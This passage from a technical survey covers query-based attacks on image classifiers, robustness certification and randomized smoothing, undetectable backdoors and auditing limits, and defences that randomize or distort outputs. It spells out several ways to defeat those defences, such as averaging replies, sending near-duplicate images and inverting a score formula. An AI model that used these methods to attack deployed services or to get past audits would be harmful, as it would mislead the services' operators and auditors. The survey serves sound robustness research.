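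Depth also made bends from different neurons there sometimes look as if they came from one, so the attack recovered neurons that don't exist. It also left some weights undetermined until the attacker searched for more informative bends. The attack assumes that the attacker knows the architecture and can submit any real numbers as input, and that the network is fully connected and computes with high precision. Services that accept only 8-bit images don't allow arbitrary real inputs. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) addresses the assumption that the architecture is known.

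Even a copy that agrees with the target 98% of the time does not quite give the attacker white-box access. Adversarial examples often lie close to the decision boundary, where small errors in the copy matter most, so the attacker would still have to check them on the target.

Exact copying is also poor value for most attackers. At Google's 2019 price of $1.50 per 1,000 queries, the 439 million queries for the MNIST network would cost about $660,000 and recover only the signs. With the same number of queries, RayS could attack more than a million photographs, based on its median of 328 queries per photograph on a much larger network.

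### A transfer attack with a conditional guarantee

An attacker who wants to change the label of one image needs a copy that is accurate only near that image. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, use this idea in an attack that comes with a proof of success. The attacker first gets the target's labels for 300 images, namely the one to be attacked and 299 similar ones, and trains a surrogate on them. Each round then has three steps:

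1. The attacker uses the surrogate's gradients to find an adversarial example for the surrogate within the perturbation limit ε.
2. The attacker submits it to the target and stops if it works there too.
3. Otherwise the attacker adds it to the training data with the target's label, retrains the surrogate and shrinks the search region around the failed example.

The new radius is a fraction t of the distance between the last two attempts, so attempts j − 1 and j are at most t^(j−1)·ε apart. Let γ be the fastest rate at which the surrogate's scores can change, and suppose that on every training image the surrogate's top score leads the next by more than 2c. The attack is then certain to succeed by the time

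t^(j−1)·ε ≤ c/γ.

At that point, two successive attempts are so close that the surrogate must give them the same label. The newer attempt fools the surrogate, so this label is wrong. The older attempt is in the surrogate's training data, where the surrogate matches the target. The target must therefore have given the older attempt the same wrong label, so the attack had already succeeded.

The proof assumes that step 1 succeeds in every round, even as the region shrinks and the surrogate learns from each failure. If the target has no adversarial example within the limit, the conclusion is false, so at least one assumption must fail. The lemma therefore can't establish that an arbitrary model is vulnerable. The guarantee may also take effect too late. With t = 0.99, as in the experiments, and γε/c = 100, it needs about 460 rounds. A budget of 500 queries leaves 200 after the first 300 labels,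 which is enough to guarantee success only if γε/c is below about 7.5.

In label-only tests on 100 ImageNet photographs, Chistyakova and Pautov report 100% success against a ResNet-50 with an average of 488 queries. The mean ℓ∞ distance was 0.153, above the stated limit of 0.125, so some of these successes exceeded it. HopSkipJump's mean distance was 0.361 with about 500 queries. Chistyakova and Pautov did not compare their attack with RayS, which offers no guarantee but reached a median distance of 8/255, or about 0.03, with 328 queries in other tests on a ResNet-50.

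### From an efficient attacker to a robust learner

*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* proves that if a certain kind of attacker that needs few queries exists for a family of classifiers, a defender can learn a robust member of that family from relatively few training examples.

The attacker must be perfect, meaning that it finds an adversarial example for every given input that has one. It may query only permitted perturbations of those inputs, and the number of queries may grow only in proportion to the number of inputs. Such an attacker exists for linear classifiers when perturbations are limited in ℓ1 norm. In 100 dimensions, it queries each input and the 200 corners of the ℓ1 ball around it. These queries are enough because if all the corners have the same label, so does the whole ball.

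The family must also be properly compressible. This means that from any n labelled examples one can pick a small subset, of order V·log n, from which a fixed procedure rebuilds a member of the family that labels all n correctly. V is the family's VC dimension, the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. Finally, some member of the family must make no errors even under attack. The defender then needs order

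s·log² s examples, with s = V/e²,

to learn a classifier whose error under attack is at most e. The best general method known when the paper appeared could need a number of examples exponential in V.

The proof reduces robust learning to ordinary learning on a larger training set. The defender adds every point that the attacker would query to the training set. The defender knows the correct labels because the ideal classifier gives every permitted perturbation the same label as the original. If a classifier labels the enlarged set correctly, the attacker would make the same queries and get the same replies as it would against the ideal classifier, so it would find no adversarial examples. Since the attacker is perfect, there are none around the training inputs.

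A compression argument then extends the result to new inputs. The defender can identify each added point by the original example it came from and the query number, so a small part of the original data and a few extra bits are enough to rebuild the classifier. A classifier that can be rebuilt from so little data is unlikely to have merely memorized its training set.

The theorem also implies that if a properly compressible family has a robust member but learning one takes far more examples than this, no perfect attacker of this kind exists. The paper suggests that the difficulty of robust learning may then matter less in practice, because adversarial examples would be hard to find. But the theorem rules out only perfect attackers, and most real attackers don't need to be perfect.

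## Certifying robustness through queries

A company that relies on a vendor's classifier may want to know how robust the classifier is. If the vendor keeps the weights secret, the company's auditor can only submit inputs and read labels, as an attacker would. The auditor can measure ordinary accuracy with one query per labelled test example. Measuring robustness is harder, because the auditor has to establish for each example that no permitted change leads to a wrong label, and there are usually far too many changes to try them all.

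### Inputs that five queries can settle

In *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner define when such an audit is possible. The auditor gets m random examples, may make q label queries to the classifier f, and must estimate the adversarial risk AR(f, ε). A family of classifiers is certifiable if some auditor's estimate is within τ of the true value with probability at least 1 − η, for every classifier in the family and every data distribution. The numbers m and q may depend only on τ and η.

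Their positive example is the family of half-planes, classifiers in the plane with one straight decision boundary. The attacker may move each point x by up to 1 in the ℓ1 norm, so the reachable points form a diamond with corners one unit above, below, left and right of x. A straight line cannot cut into the diamond without cutting off at least one corner. The auditor therefore needs only five queries per example, one at x and one at each corner. If all five labels are correct, x has no adversarial example.

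The share of vulnerable examples in the sample is then an estimate of the adversarial risk. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that it is off by more than τ is at most

2·exp(−2mτ²).

For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, m must be at least ln(40)/(2 × 0.05²), or 738 examples. At five queries per example, the audit takes 3,690 queries. A linear classifier with d features requires 2d + 1 queries per example, so with 100 features the same audit takes 148,338 queries.

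### Round perturbation limits

If the limit is 1 in the ℓ2 norm, the reachable points form a disc, and no finite number of queries is always enough, even for half-planes. Suppose all the data sit at a single point x, and the auditor has to decide whether the boundary cuts the disc around it. Infinitely many lines are tangent to the disc, and each queried point lies on at most two of them. An opponent who makes up the replies one at a time can therefore always keep a range of tangents consistent with every reply. When the auditor stops, the opponent picks a tangent from that range that passes through no queried point. Shifting this line very slightly towards x makes it cut the disc, and shifting it very slightly away makes it miss. Neither shift changes any reply, so the auditor's conclusion is wrong for one of the two resulting classifiers.

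Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner proved this only for auditors who don't choose queries at random. Choosing them at random would not help an auditor with a fixed query budget, because if the boundary's direction is random and the shift is small enough, the queries will almost certainly miss the thin strip between the two candidate boundaries. The result is a worst case, in which all the data lie almost exactly one unit from the boundary. If few examples lie so near that distance, an auditor who locates the boundary by bisection will misjudge few examples.

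Tolerant certification removes the difficulty by allowing any answer in borderline cases. The estimate may fall anywhere between the risk for a limit of 1 and the risk for a slightly larger limit of 1 + γ, with an error of up to τ. The auditor can then draw a regular polygon that contains the smaller disc and fits inside the larger one, and query its corners. A boundary that crosses the smaller disc cuts off at least one corner, and any corner that gets the wrong label is an adversarial example within 1 + γ.

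The number of corners grows in proportion to 1/√γ. The audit needs eight corners and 6,642 queries with γ = 0.1, and 23 corners and 17,712 queries with γ = 0.01. The method scales badly with dimension. In 100 dimensions with γ = 0.1, a flat-sided shape that fits between the two balls needs more than 10³⁷ corners. An auditor who knows that the classifier is linear can avoid needing so many corners by locating its boundary instead.

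Tolerance does not help with single-point functions, which return 1 at one secret point p and 0 everywhere else. After any finite number of queries that all return 0, p could still be inside the smaller disc or outside the larger one. This family has a VC dimension of only 1, so even a family with very low VC dimension can be impossible to certify. An attacker who can only query has the same difficulty finding p.

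### Witness sets

A witness set for an input x is a set of points whose labels determine whether x has a permitted change that alters its label, whichever classifier in the family produced them. For half-plane classifiers with changes limited in ℓ1 distance, x and the four corners of the permitted region form a witness set. Any family with witness sets of bounded size is certifiable.

Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner give a condition under which finite witness sets exist. Each classifier in the family cuts a piece out of the region an attacker can reach from x. If every such piece contains one of a finite number of smallest pieces, one query in each smallest piece is enough. For half-planes and the diamond, the smallest pieces are the four corners. The condition fails for half-planes and the disc, because every point on the boundary circle is a smallest piece: some line touches the disc only there.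 It also fails for single-point functions, because every point in the disc is a smallest piece.

Auditing is also connected to attacking. Suppose a perfect attacker, like the one in the previous section, chooses all its queries in advance. Those queries form a witness set, because the attacker's failure on an input proves that the input has no adversarial example. Nobody has fully characterized the families for which robustness audits are possible. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) conjectures that some measure of a family's complexity determines whether a weaker kind of audit is possible, but does not identify the measure.

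### Randomized smoothing

A deep network can contain very narrow regions of error, much like a single-point function, so a small witness set is not a realistic hope. Randomized smoothing instead replaces the network f with a new classifier g that a limited number of queries can certify. To label x, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of x, submits them to f and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move x without changing that label. If f gives the top label to a share p_A of the noisy copies and the runner-up to a share p_B, then g is constant within an ℓ2 distance of

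R = (σ/2)·[Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With two labels, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

An attacker who moves x by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. If r is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so the vote cannot change much. In the worst case, f has a flat boundary perpendicular to the move, and the cloud moves towards the side where f gives other labels. The top label's share then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.25, for example, certifying a radius of 0.5 requires f to give the top label to at least 97.7% of noisy copies. The proof assumes nothing about f, and no larger radius can be proved from the label shares alone.

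An auditor has to estimate p_A from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top label and another 100,000 to compute a lower bound on its share. They then used this bound in the formula. If the bound was one half or less, the procedure issued no certificate. Each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds, and 100,100 queries would have cost about $150 at Google's 2019 price.

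Sampling also limits the radius the auditor can certify. Even if all n copies get the same label, the auditor can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is at least 0.001^(1/n).

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Largest certifiable radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |

More noise gives larger radii but makes photographs harder to recognize. The next table shows Cohen and colleagues' best results on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 as f.

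| ℓ2 radius | Correct without an attack | Correct and certified at this radius | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

These radii are small compared with the ℓ2 limits of 5 and 10 in the attacks described earlier. A change of one 8-bit level to every colour value of a 224 by 224 photograph has an ℓ2 norm of 1.52, so a certificate for radius 0.5 does not cover it. A change of 0.05 to every value, the limit in many ℓ∞ attacks, has a norm of 19.4. *Position* (2025) argues more generally that certified robustness does not yet imply that a model is secure.

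### The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier

The guarantee applies to g, not f. Suppose f is a single-point function. Random noise almost never lands exactly on p, so all 100,000 copies get the label 0 and the auditor certifies a radius of 3.81σ. This certificate is correct for g, which returns 0 everywhere, but f still fails at p. When f is linear, f and g coincide, and the formula gives the exact distance to the boundary.

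Customers therefore benefit only if the service answers every request with a vote. A vote takes much less computation without a certificate. With 100 noisy copies per photograph, Cohen and colleagues made each prediction in 0.15 seconds, but the procedure abstained on 12% of photographs. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can also make it abstain by moving an input to where the vote is nearly tied. Noise that a service adds only to confuse attackers carries no guarantee of robustness.

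An auditor also cannot expect useful certificates from smoothing just any model. According to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), smoothing in practice needs a base model trained to handle noise. Ordinary networks have rarely seen images as noisy as those used in smoothing and often mislabel them.

### Cheaper certificates

Researchers still commonly use 10,000 to 100,000 noisy copies per input, as in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025). *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying the 50,000 ImageNet test images with 100,000 copies each would take more than 1,500 hours on a GPU.

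An auditor can save queries by fixing the radius in advance and stopping as soon as the answer is clear. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) does this with confidence bounds that stay valid however often the auditor checks them. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the average number of samples fell from 1,976 with an earlier adaptive method to 531 for a radius of 0.5, and from 4,623 to 2,130 for a radius of 2. The paper also proves lower bounds that match its methods, so better statistics alone will not save many more samples on these estimation problems.

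Accepting a smaller radius also saves queries. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, applied smoothing to LLaVA 1.6, a language model that accepts images. They added noise to the image, used a second language model to classify each reply as harmful or harmless, and took the majority label. With 100 noisy images, they certified about half the radius that 10,000 allowed. Using 100 images took 2.8 seconds, compared with 38 seconds for 1,000. The guarantee covers changes to the image but not to the prompt, and finding suitable random noise for text is an open problem.

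*RRISE* trains a network to predict the outcome of the vote, and uses a separate set of inputs to calibrate how far to trust the predictions. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, weaken the guarantee itself. They use a test that approves or rejects each prediction, calibrated so that, on average, an attacker changes the label and the test still approves it for at most 5% of future inputs. On ImageNet with a radius of 0.14, both the test and ordinary smoothing used 50 runs of the model to choose the label. The test then needed one more run, compared with 1,950 for ordinary smoothing, and certified 56% of inputs rather than 70%.

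That average does not apply to any particular input or class, and all the failures could fall on one kind of image. An attacker who can choose which image to attack may look for those failures, so this less demanding test is a weaker defence than a certificate for each input.

Other work aims for larger radii at a given accuracy. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves that the noise level can vary between inputs as long as it is constant within each certified region. A service can then add little noise to images that are hard to classify under heavy noise, and more to the others.

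### A failed attack is not a certificate

Certifying a model's robustness can take far more queries than attacking it, because an attacker needs to find only one failure, while a certificate has to rule out all of them. The label-only DPAttack fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 with a median of 39 queries per photograph, whereas the standard smoothing certificate takes 100,100 queries to certify one photograph within a small radius.

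An attack's failure does not prove that a model is robust, because another attack may succeed. In the tests by Liu and colleagues described earlier, an auditor using only HopSkipJump would have passed 79% of the photographs, although RayS broke all of them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) therefore distinguishes auditing, which searches for failures, from verification, which rules them out but requires much more computation.

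A failed search can support a narrower conclusion. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) treats an audit as a series of bets against the claim that a model meets a target accuracy on every sizeable group of inputs. Suppose the target is 90%, and the auditor suspects that accuracy on some group is only 70%. The auditor starts with a stake of 1, triples it after each wrong answer and multiplies it by 7/9 after each right one. Each factor is the probability of that answer at 70% accuracy divided by its probability at 90%. If the stake reaches 20, as it would if the first three answers were wrong, the auditor can reject the claim with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm, however it chose the groups and whenever it stops.

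The auditor can also test the opposite claim, that its strategy will eventually find a failing group. Rejecting that claim shows only that the model passed this audit. Zhou and colleagues prove that, as the budget grows, passing becomes equivalent to robustness if the strategy is certain to converge on a failing group whenever one exists. Their groups must make up a minimum share of all inputs, so isolated adversarial examples don't count as failures.

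Choosing queries adaptively does not always help find rare failures. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* analyzes triggers scattered at random over a fraction r of all inputs. Earlier replies then don't help locate a trigger, so even an adaptive auditor with m queries finds one with probability at most m·r. With 100,000 queries and one trigger per million inputs, that probability is at most 10%.

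A dishonest vendor can hide failures even more thoroughly. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to add a backdoor to any classifier with a digital signature scheme, which lets only the holder of a secret key sign a message. The key holder can change the label of any input by perturbing it slightly. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm without the key can find an input on which the original and altered classifiers differ. If the original has no adversarial examples, an efficient auditor who certifies it from queries will therefore also certify the altered version, in which every input has an adversarial example.

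Access to the weights does not always solve this. For some training methods, Goldwasser and colleagues built backdoors that no efficient algorithm can detect, even from the weights and the training data. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes backdoors that an auditor cannot detect with any amount of computing power.

Smoothing can neutralize a backdoor without detecting it, because the certificate for the smoothed classifier g holds whatever the base classifier f contains. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse such a defence, which works only if the defender knows a limit on the size of the backdoor's perturbations. A vendor who knows how much noise the defender will add can design a backdoor that uses larger perturbations, and the noise needed to remove it may make the classifier useless on ordinary inputs.

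## Random and altered outputs as a defence

A service can make query attacks harder without retraining its model by making its replies less informative. It can add random noise to every query, report misleading scores, or answer from a changing set of models. Each of these defences makes some known attacks fail or need more queries. Attackers who know about the defence can often undo much of its effect by averaging replies, changing how they search, or ignoring the scores.

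### Noise added to every query

Qin, Fan and colleagues analysed the simplest of these methods in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021). For a query x, the service returns the model's scores for x + νv, where v is standard normal noise drawn anew for each query and ν sets its size. Unlike randomized smoothing, this defence runs the model only once per query and provides no certified guarantee of robustness.

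An attacker who estimates gradients compares the score at x with the score at x + μu, where μu is a small random step. Under the defence, the difference becomes

f(x + μu + νv₁) − f(x + νv₂).

The attacker chose μu but doesn't know v₁ or v₂. If the score is nearly linear over such short distances, the attacker's step changes it by a typical amount μ‖∇f‖, and the two unknown shifts change it by √2·ν‖∇f‖. With α = ν/μ, the noise is √2·α times as large as the signal, and the difference has the wrong sign with probability

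(1/π)·arctan(√2·α).

This is 30% for α = 1 and 49% for α = 20.

At equal noise, about 70% of comparisons are therefore still correct. Qin and colleagues found that NES, the gradient-estimation attack by Ilyas and colleagues, almost never failed on CIFAR-10 images when ν and μ were both 0.01. An attacker can increase μ to reduce the effect of the noise, but longer steps make the gradient estimate less accurate. On ImageNet, raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8%.

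Noise affects attackers more than customers because attackers often work close to the decision boundary. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, found that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 changed the labels of about 2% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images and about a quarter of the queries made by label-only attacks. On ImageNet, it cut the average success rate of six attacks, each limited to 20,000 queries, from 87.9% to 10.0%. The ResNet-50 model's accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 76.1% to 75.5%.

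Qin and colleagues object that such tests overestimate how well small noise protects a model, because the attackers don't adjust their step size. In their own tests, attackers tuned their step size μ and could average several replies. With noise of ν = 0.02, Square still succeeded on about 90% of ImageNet photographs against a ResNet-50. This noise lowered ordinary accuracy from 74.9% to 73.0% on ImageNet and from 96.6% to 93.6% on CIFAR-10, where it nearly doubled the number of errors.

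A network fine-tuned on noisy images can tolerate more noise, so Qin and colleagues raised ν to 0.05 after this training. Square's failure rate then rose from 11.6% to 37.8% on CIFAR-10, but only from 10.1% to 14.6% on ImageNet. Adding the same noise to an adversarially trained ImageNet network raised Square's failure rate from 15.9% to 38.6%, with an ordinary accuracy of 58%.

### An upper bound on one attack

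Qin and colleagues also prove that the expected number of queries a gradient-estimation attack needs is at most of order

(α + √2/2)² · d³ · C.

Here d is the number of colour values, and C depends on how fast the score can change, the perturbation limit and the accuracy required. Compared with no noise, α = 1 multiplies this bound by 5.8 and α = 20 multiplies it by about 860.

The theorem guarantees that the attack converges within a certain number of queries. Noise weakens that guarantee, but this doesn't prove that attackers need more queries, because the attack may still finish much earlier. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, d³ is about 3.4 × 10¹⁵, whereas NES takes thousands of queries in practice. The theorem also covers only one attack, and it guarantees only that the attack gets near a point where a smoothed version of the score is almost flat. That point may not be an adversarial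 example.

A second theorem, about random search, has the same limitation. It gives an upper bound, which rises with ν, on the probability that noise misleads the attacker, but it does not show that the noise misleads the attacker at all. *Dashed Line Defense* criticizes the analysis for giving upper bounds where a defender needs lower ones. Głuch and Urbanke's random cells do have a lower bound, but it is tiny for photographs.

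### Averaging the noise away

An attacker can send the same input many times and average the replies. Suppose a step lowers a score by 0.01, and noise gives each reply a standard deviation of 0.1. With one reply per point, the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so the attacker gets its sign right only about 53% of the time. With M replies per point, the standard deviation falls to 0.1 × √(2/M). For the gap of 0.01 to equal two standard deviations, M must satisfy

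0.01 = 2 × 0.1 × √(2/M),

which gives M = 800. The comparison then takes 1,600 queries instead of 2, and its sign is right about 98% of the time.

With twice as much noise, the attacker would need four times as many replies. A larger step that lowers the score by 0.05 would require only 32 replies per point. If Square's mean of 73 queries per photograph grew 800-fold, to 58,400, the price of an attack would rise from 11 cents to about $88 at Google's 2019 rate. The adversarial example would still exist, and the defender can't keep adding noise without losing accuracy.

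Attackers rarely need to be right 98% of the time. Gradient estimation combines many inaccurate measurements, so querying a new direction can be as useful as repeating an old one. Random search keeps or rejects each change after a single comparison, so it should benefit more from averaging repeated queries.

Measurements broadly agree. Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, attacked a VGG19 network defended by input noise. Averaging over repeated queries reduced the network's accuracy under attack from 27.1% to 3.2% with the same total number of queries. The first row of the table gives this accuracy, and the other rows give the attack's failure rate.

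| Attack and data | Total queries | Replies averaged | Withstood without averaging | Withstood with averaging | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 10 | 27.1% | 3.2% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Square, ImageNet | 10,000 | 10 | 35.3% | 17.1% | Qin and colleagues |
| NES, ImageNet | 10,000 | 10 | 76.2% | 78.1% | Qin and colleagues |
| HopSkipJump, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 5 | 77.3% | 81.8% | Byun and colleagues |
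| HopSkipJump, CIFAR-10 | 200,000 | 20 | 69.0% | 53.4% | Byun and colleagues |

Noise was a substantial obstacle to HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's labels. An attacker can reduce the effect of the noise by repeating each query and taking the most common label, but this helped only with a very large number of queries. Even then, the attack succeeded on 46.6% of images, compared with 89.2% in 5,000 queries on the undefended network.

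Byun and colleagues argue that averaging is also limited because the average of noisy scores differs from the noiseless score. Their example is the function F(x) = x·x, which equals 0 at x = 0. For an input with 150,528 values and noise of 0.01, the average reply at that point is about 15. But the noise raises this function's average by the same amount everywhere, so differences between points remain correct. In general, the differences change because averaging gives the attacker a smoothed version of the score. This need not hinder the attack, since the service the attacker has to fool is itself noisy. Nguyen and colleagues accordingly count an attack as successful if the average reply favours a wrong label.

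### Repeated inputs with the same noise

A service can defeat simple averaging by always adding the same noise to the same image. An attacker who sends one image 800 times then gets 800 identical replies. The service needs no record of past queries, because it can compute the noise from the image and a secret key.

The attacker can instead send 800 nearly identical images. Changing one colour value by one level barely affects the true score, but it produces new noise if the service computes the noise from the exact file. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 300,000 such variants, so the attacker can average the scores of 800 of them with about as many queries as before.

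The service could give similar images the same noise, but the noise would then largely cancel. If v₁ and v₂ are equal, the attacker measures

f(x + μu + νv) − f(x + νv),

which is an exact difference at a slightly shifted point. Noise can hide the difference between two nearby inputs only if it differs between them, and this difference is what lets the attacker average over neighbours.

Fixed noise also makes chance errors permanent, because the same file gets the same wrong label every time. With fresh noise, an image that gets a wrong label once may get the right one next time. If fixed noise changes the label for 2% of the near-copies of an image, an attacker who tries 100 of them has an 87% chance of finding one that the service always mislabels.

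### Misleading scores

A service can also leave the input unchanged and alter the scores after the model computes them. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), a defence from 2022, replaces the true margin with a misleading one. Its linear version divides the range of margins into intervals and reverses the slope within each, so that a small improvement for the attacker looks like a setback. An attacker who knows this can favour changes that look like setbacks. The later version, AAA-sine, uses a wave, so the reported margin rises with the true margin in some places and falls in others.

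*Dashed Line Defense* weakened the wave defence with a simple change to the Square attack. The attacker tries to lower the reported margin until progress stops, then tries to raise it, and keeps alternating. On a RegNet-Y network, this cut accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%. *Random Logit Scaling* independently tested the same idea on a CIFAR-10 network. The attack's success rate rose from 45.8% to 81.4%, but the average successful attack took 2,946 queries instead of 115.

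The method called Dashed Line Defense adds jumps to the reported margin. It divides margins into intervals of length τ and each interval into narrow bands. Let r be the position of the true margin within its interval, from 0 to 1. In alternate bands, the service reports a point h + (1 − h)r of the way up the interval, and in the others a point h(1 − r) of the way up. With τ = 6 and h = 0.3, the settings in the tests, this gives the following values:

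| True margin | Reported margin |
|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.90 |
| 2.82 | 0.95 |
| 2.70 | 3.69 |
| 2.58 | 1.03 |

An attacker who moves from 3.00 to 2.82 sees a large improvement and keeps the change. The next two true improvements look worse than 0.95, so the attacker rejects both and gets stuck.

The next table shows RegNet-Y's accuracy on ImageNet photographs after up to 2,500 queries each. Every attacker used Square with ε = 0.05, but they had different rules for accepting changes.

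| Search rule | No defence | Input noise, ν = 0.02 | AAA-sine | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only improvements | 3.1% | 53.8% | 61.7% | 76.4% |
| Reverse direction when stuck | 6.9% | 58.2% | 41.5% | 77.7% |
| Accept some setbacks at a fixed rate | 32.4% | 56.3% | 62.1% | 69.4% |
| Accept fewer setbacks over time | 61.5% | 58.4% | 62.6% | 66.3% |

Dashed Line Defense has the highest accuracy in every row, and its lowest is 66.3%. But the rule that produced the 66.3% is a poor attack, because even the undefended network kept 61.5% accuracy against it. The test therefore provides little evidence about what a strong adaptive attacker could do.

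A stronger attack would invert the formula. Reports from the first kind of band always lie in the top 70% of an interval, and those from the second kind in the bottom 30%. An attacker who knows τ and h can therefore tell which rule the service used and calculate the true margin from a single reply. For example, a reported 0.95 lies in the bottom 30% of the interval from 0 to 6, so r is about 0.47 and the true margin is about 2.82. None of the four search rules includes this calculation. Keeping τ and h secret would help only until an attacker worked them out.

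*Dashed Line Defense* also proves that the attacker's success probability falls exponentially as τ grows, even with unlimited queries. Unlike the bound for input noise, this one limits the attacker, but it covers only attackers who take small steps and keep a change only if the reported margin falls, so it does not cover one who first recovers the true margin.

### Random scaling and gradient confusion

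Random Logit Scaling multiplies all of a model's logits, the raw scores before they become probabilities, by a new random number m for each reply. The labels stay in the same order, but the margin changes from one reply to the next. With m between 0.5 and 1,000, Square's success rate on an ImageNet ResNet-50 fell from 100% to 48.5%. Input noise of 0.02 reduced it only to 75.5% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 2.1 points, while scaling did not lower accuracy.

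This defence does make the scores much less useful to customers, most of whom would in effect get a label with false certainty attached. Suppose there are two labels and the true probability of the top one is 73%. In about 99% of replies, m is above 10 and the service reports a probability of more than 99.99%.

*Random Logit Scaling* also tested averaging on CIFAR-10. Averaging 25 replies per point, Square succeeded on 97% of images against input noise of 0.01. Against random scaling, it succeeded on 72% to 74% with 100 replies per point. Without averaging, the success rate barely rises between 5,000 and 10,000 queries, which the paper interprets as a sign of genuine robustness. But the plateau shows only that this attack stops making progress, and the averaging test shows that an attacker who averages replies can succeed on more images.

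The attacker may not need to average replies, because the paper's threat model lets the attacker see the scaled logits. If the true logits are 6, 4 and 1, and the random factor m is 3, the service returns 18, 12 and 3. Dividing the gap between the top two logits by the gap between the highest and lowest cancels m, since (18 − 12)/(18 − 3) = (6 − 4)/(6 − 1) = 0.4. This ratio reaches zero exactly when the top two labels tie, and an attacker could minimize it with one reply per point. Rounding the scores would make this harder, as would returning probabilities so extreme that most of them round to zero.

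*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* presents a defence without randomness. For each query, the service uses the model's gradients to alter the output probabilities so that the margin appears to fall in a misleading direction, while keeping the top label the same. Repeating a query returns the same altered scores, so an attacker can't remove the error by averaging.

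The reported direction is often fairly close to the true one. During Square attacks on ten CIFAR-10 images, the angle between them averaged about 25° to 28°, compared with 8° to 10° for AAA. For very small random steps, an angle of 28° gives the wrong sign about 16% of the time. An attacker following a gradient that was 28° off would still make 88% as much progress per step as one following the true gradient. The paper acknowledges that its angle measurements don't establish why the defence works.

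The paper attacked a vision transformer with up to 1,000 queries per image, using either averaging or the reversing attack. The more successful of the two had a success rate of 30.1% against gradient confusion, 36.2% against random scaling and 40.5% against AAA. The ordinary Square attack had reached 33.8% against gradient confusion in the paper's main test on the same network, so both adaptive attacks were weaker than the standard one and 30.1% understates the worst case. Gradient confusion also adds about 15% to computing time and moves an average of about 29 percentage points of probability from some labels to others.

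### Attackers who ignore the scores

All the methods that alter scores after the model has run leave the winning label unchanged. Their designers present this as an advantage because accuracy on ordinary inputs doesn't fall. It also means that an attacker who sees only labels gets the same replies as from the undefended model.

Nguyen and colleagues confirmed this for AAA with a label-only attack called SignFlip. Under attack, a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 kept 20.5% accuracy without the defence and 20.4% with it, and a VGG19 kept 6.4% and 5.7% respectively. Input noise, which can change labels, raised both models' accuracy under attack to about 86%, although this attacker did not average replies. The noise lowered ordinary accuracy by about three to four points.

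The best label-only attack therefore limits how much protection altered scores can give. Against an undefended ResNet-50, the label-only DPAttack needed only about two and a half times as many queries on average as Square. Even if altered scores were useless to an attacker, they would increase the average number of queries needed against such a network by no more than this factor.

### Models that change between queries

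A moving-target defence uses several models, either choosing one at random for each query or switching models on a schedule. With random choice, the attacker may compare one model's score at x with another model's score at x + μu, so disagreement between the models acts as noise. If their scores for an image have a standard deviation of 0.1, resolving a gap of 0.01 takes about 800 replies per point, as before. With scheduled switching, the attacker faces a fixed model until the next switch. A fast attack like DPAttack could easily finish before then, but the result would also have to fool the next model.

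When a network has random internal noise, each reply comes from a slightly different model, so tests of such networks give some idea of what choosing a model at random can achieve. Parametric noise injection adds noise to the weights or the activations, the values passed between layers. Byun and colleagues found that it cut HopSkipJump's success rate within 10,000 queries on CIFAR-10 from 89.2% to 20.6%. Input noise of 0.01 cut it to 22.7%, with an accuracy on ordinary images of 90.6%, compared with 85.2% for parametric noise injection. The training for parametric noise injection also includes adversarial examples, which may account for part of its effect.

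Nguyen and colleagues add noise only to the activations of an already trained network. This can disturb the attacker more than input noise does for the same loss of ordinary accuracy, if the margin is more sensitive to the hidden values than to the pixels. On the VGG19 for CIFAR-10, accuracy under the Square attack was 58.4% with activation noise and 27.1% with input noise. When the attacker averaged ten replies per point within the same 10,000 queries, accuracy with activation noise fell to 23.1%.

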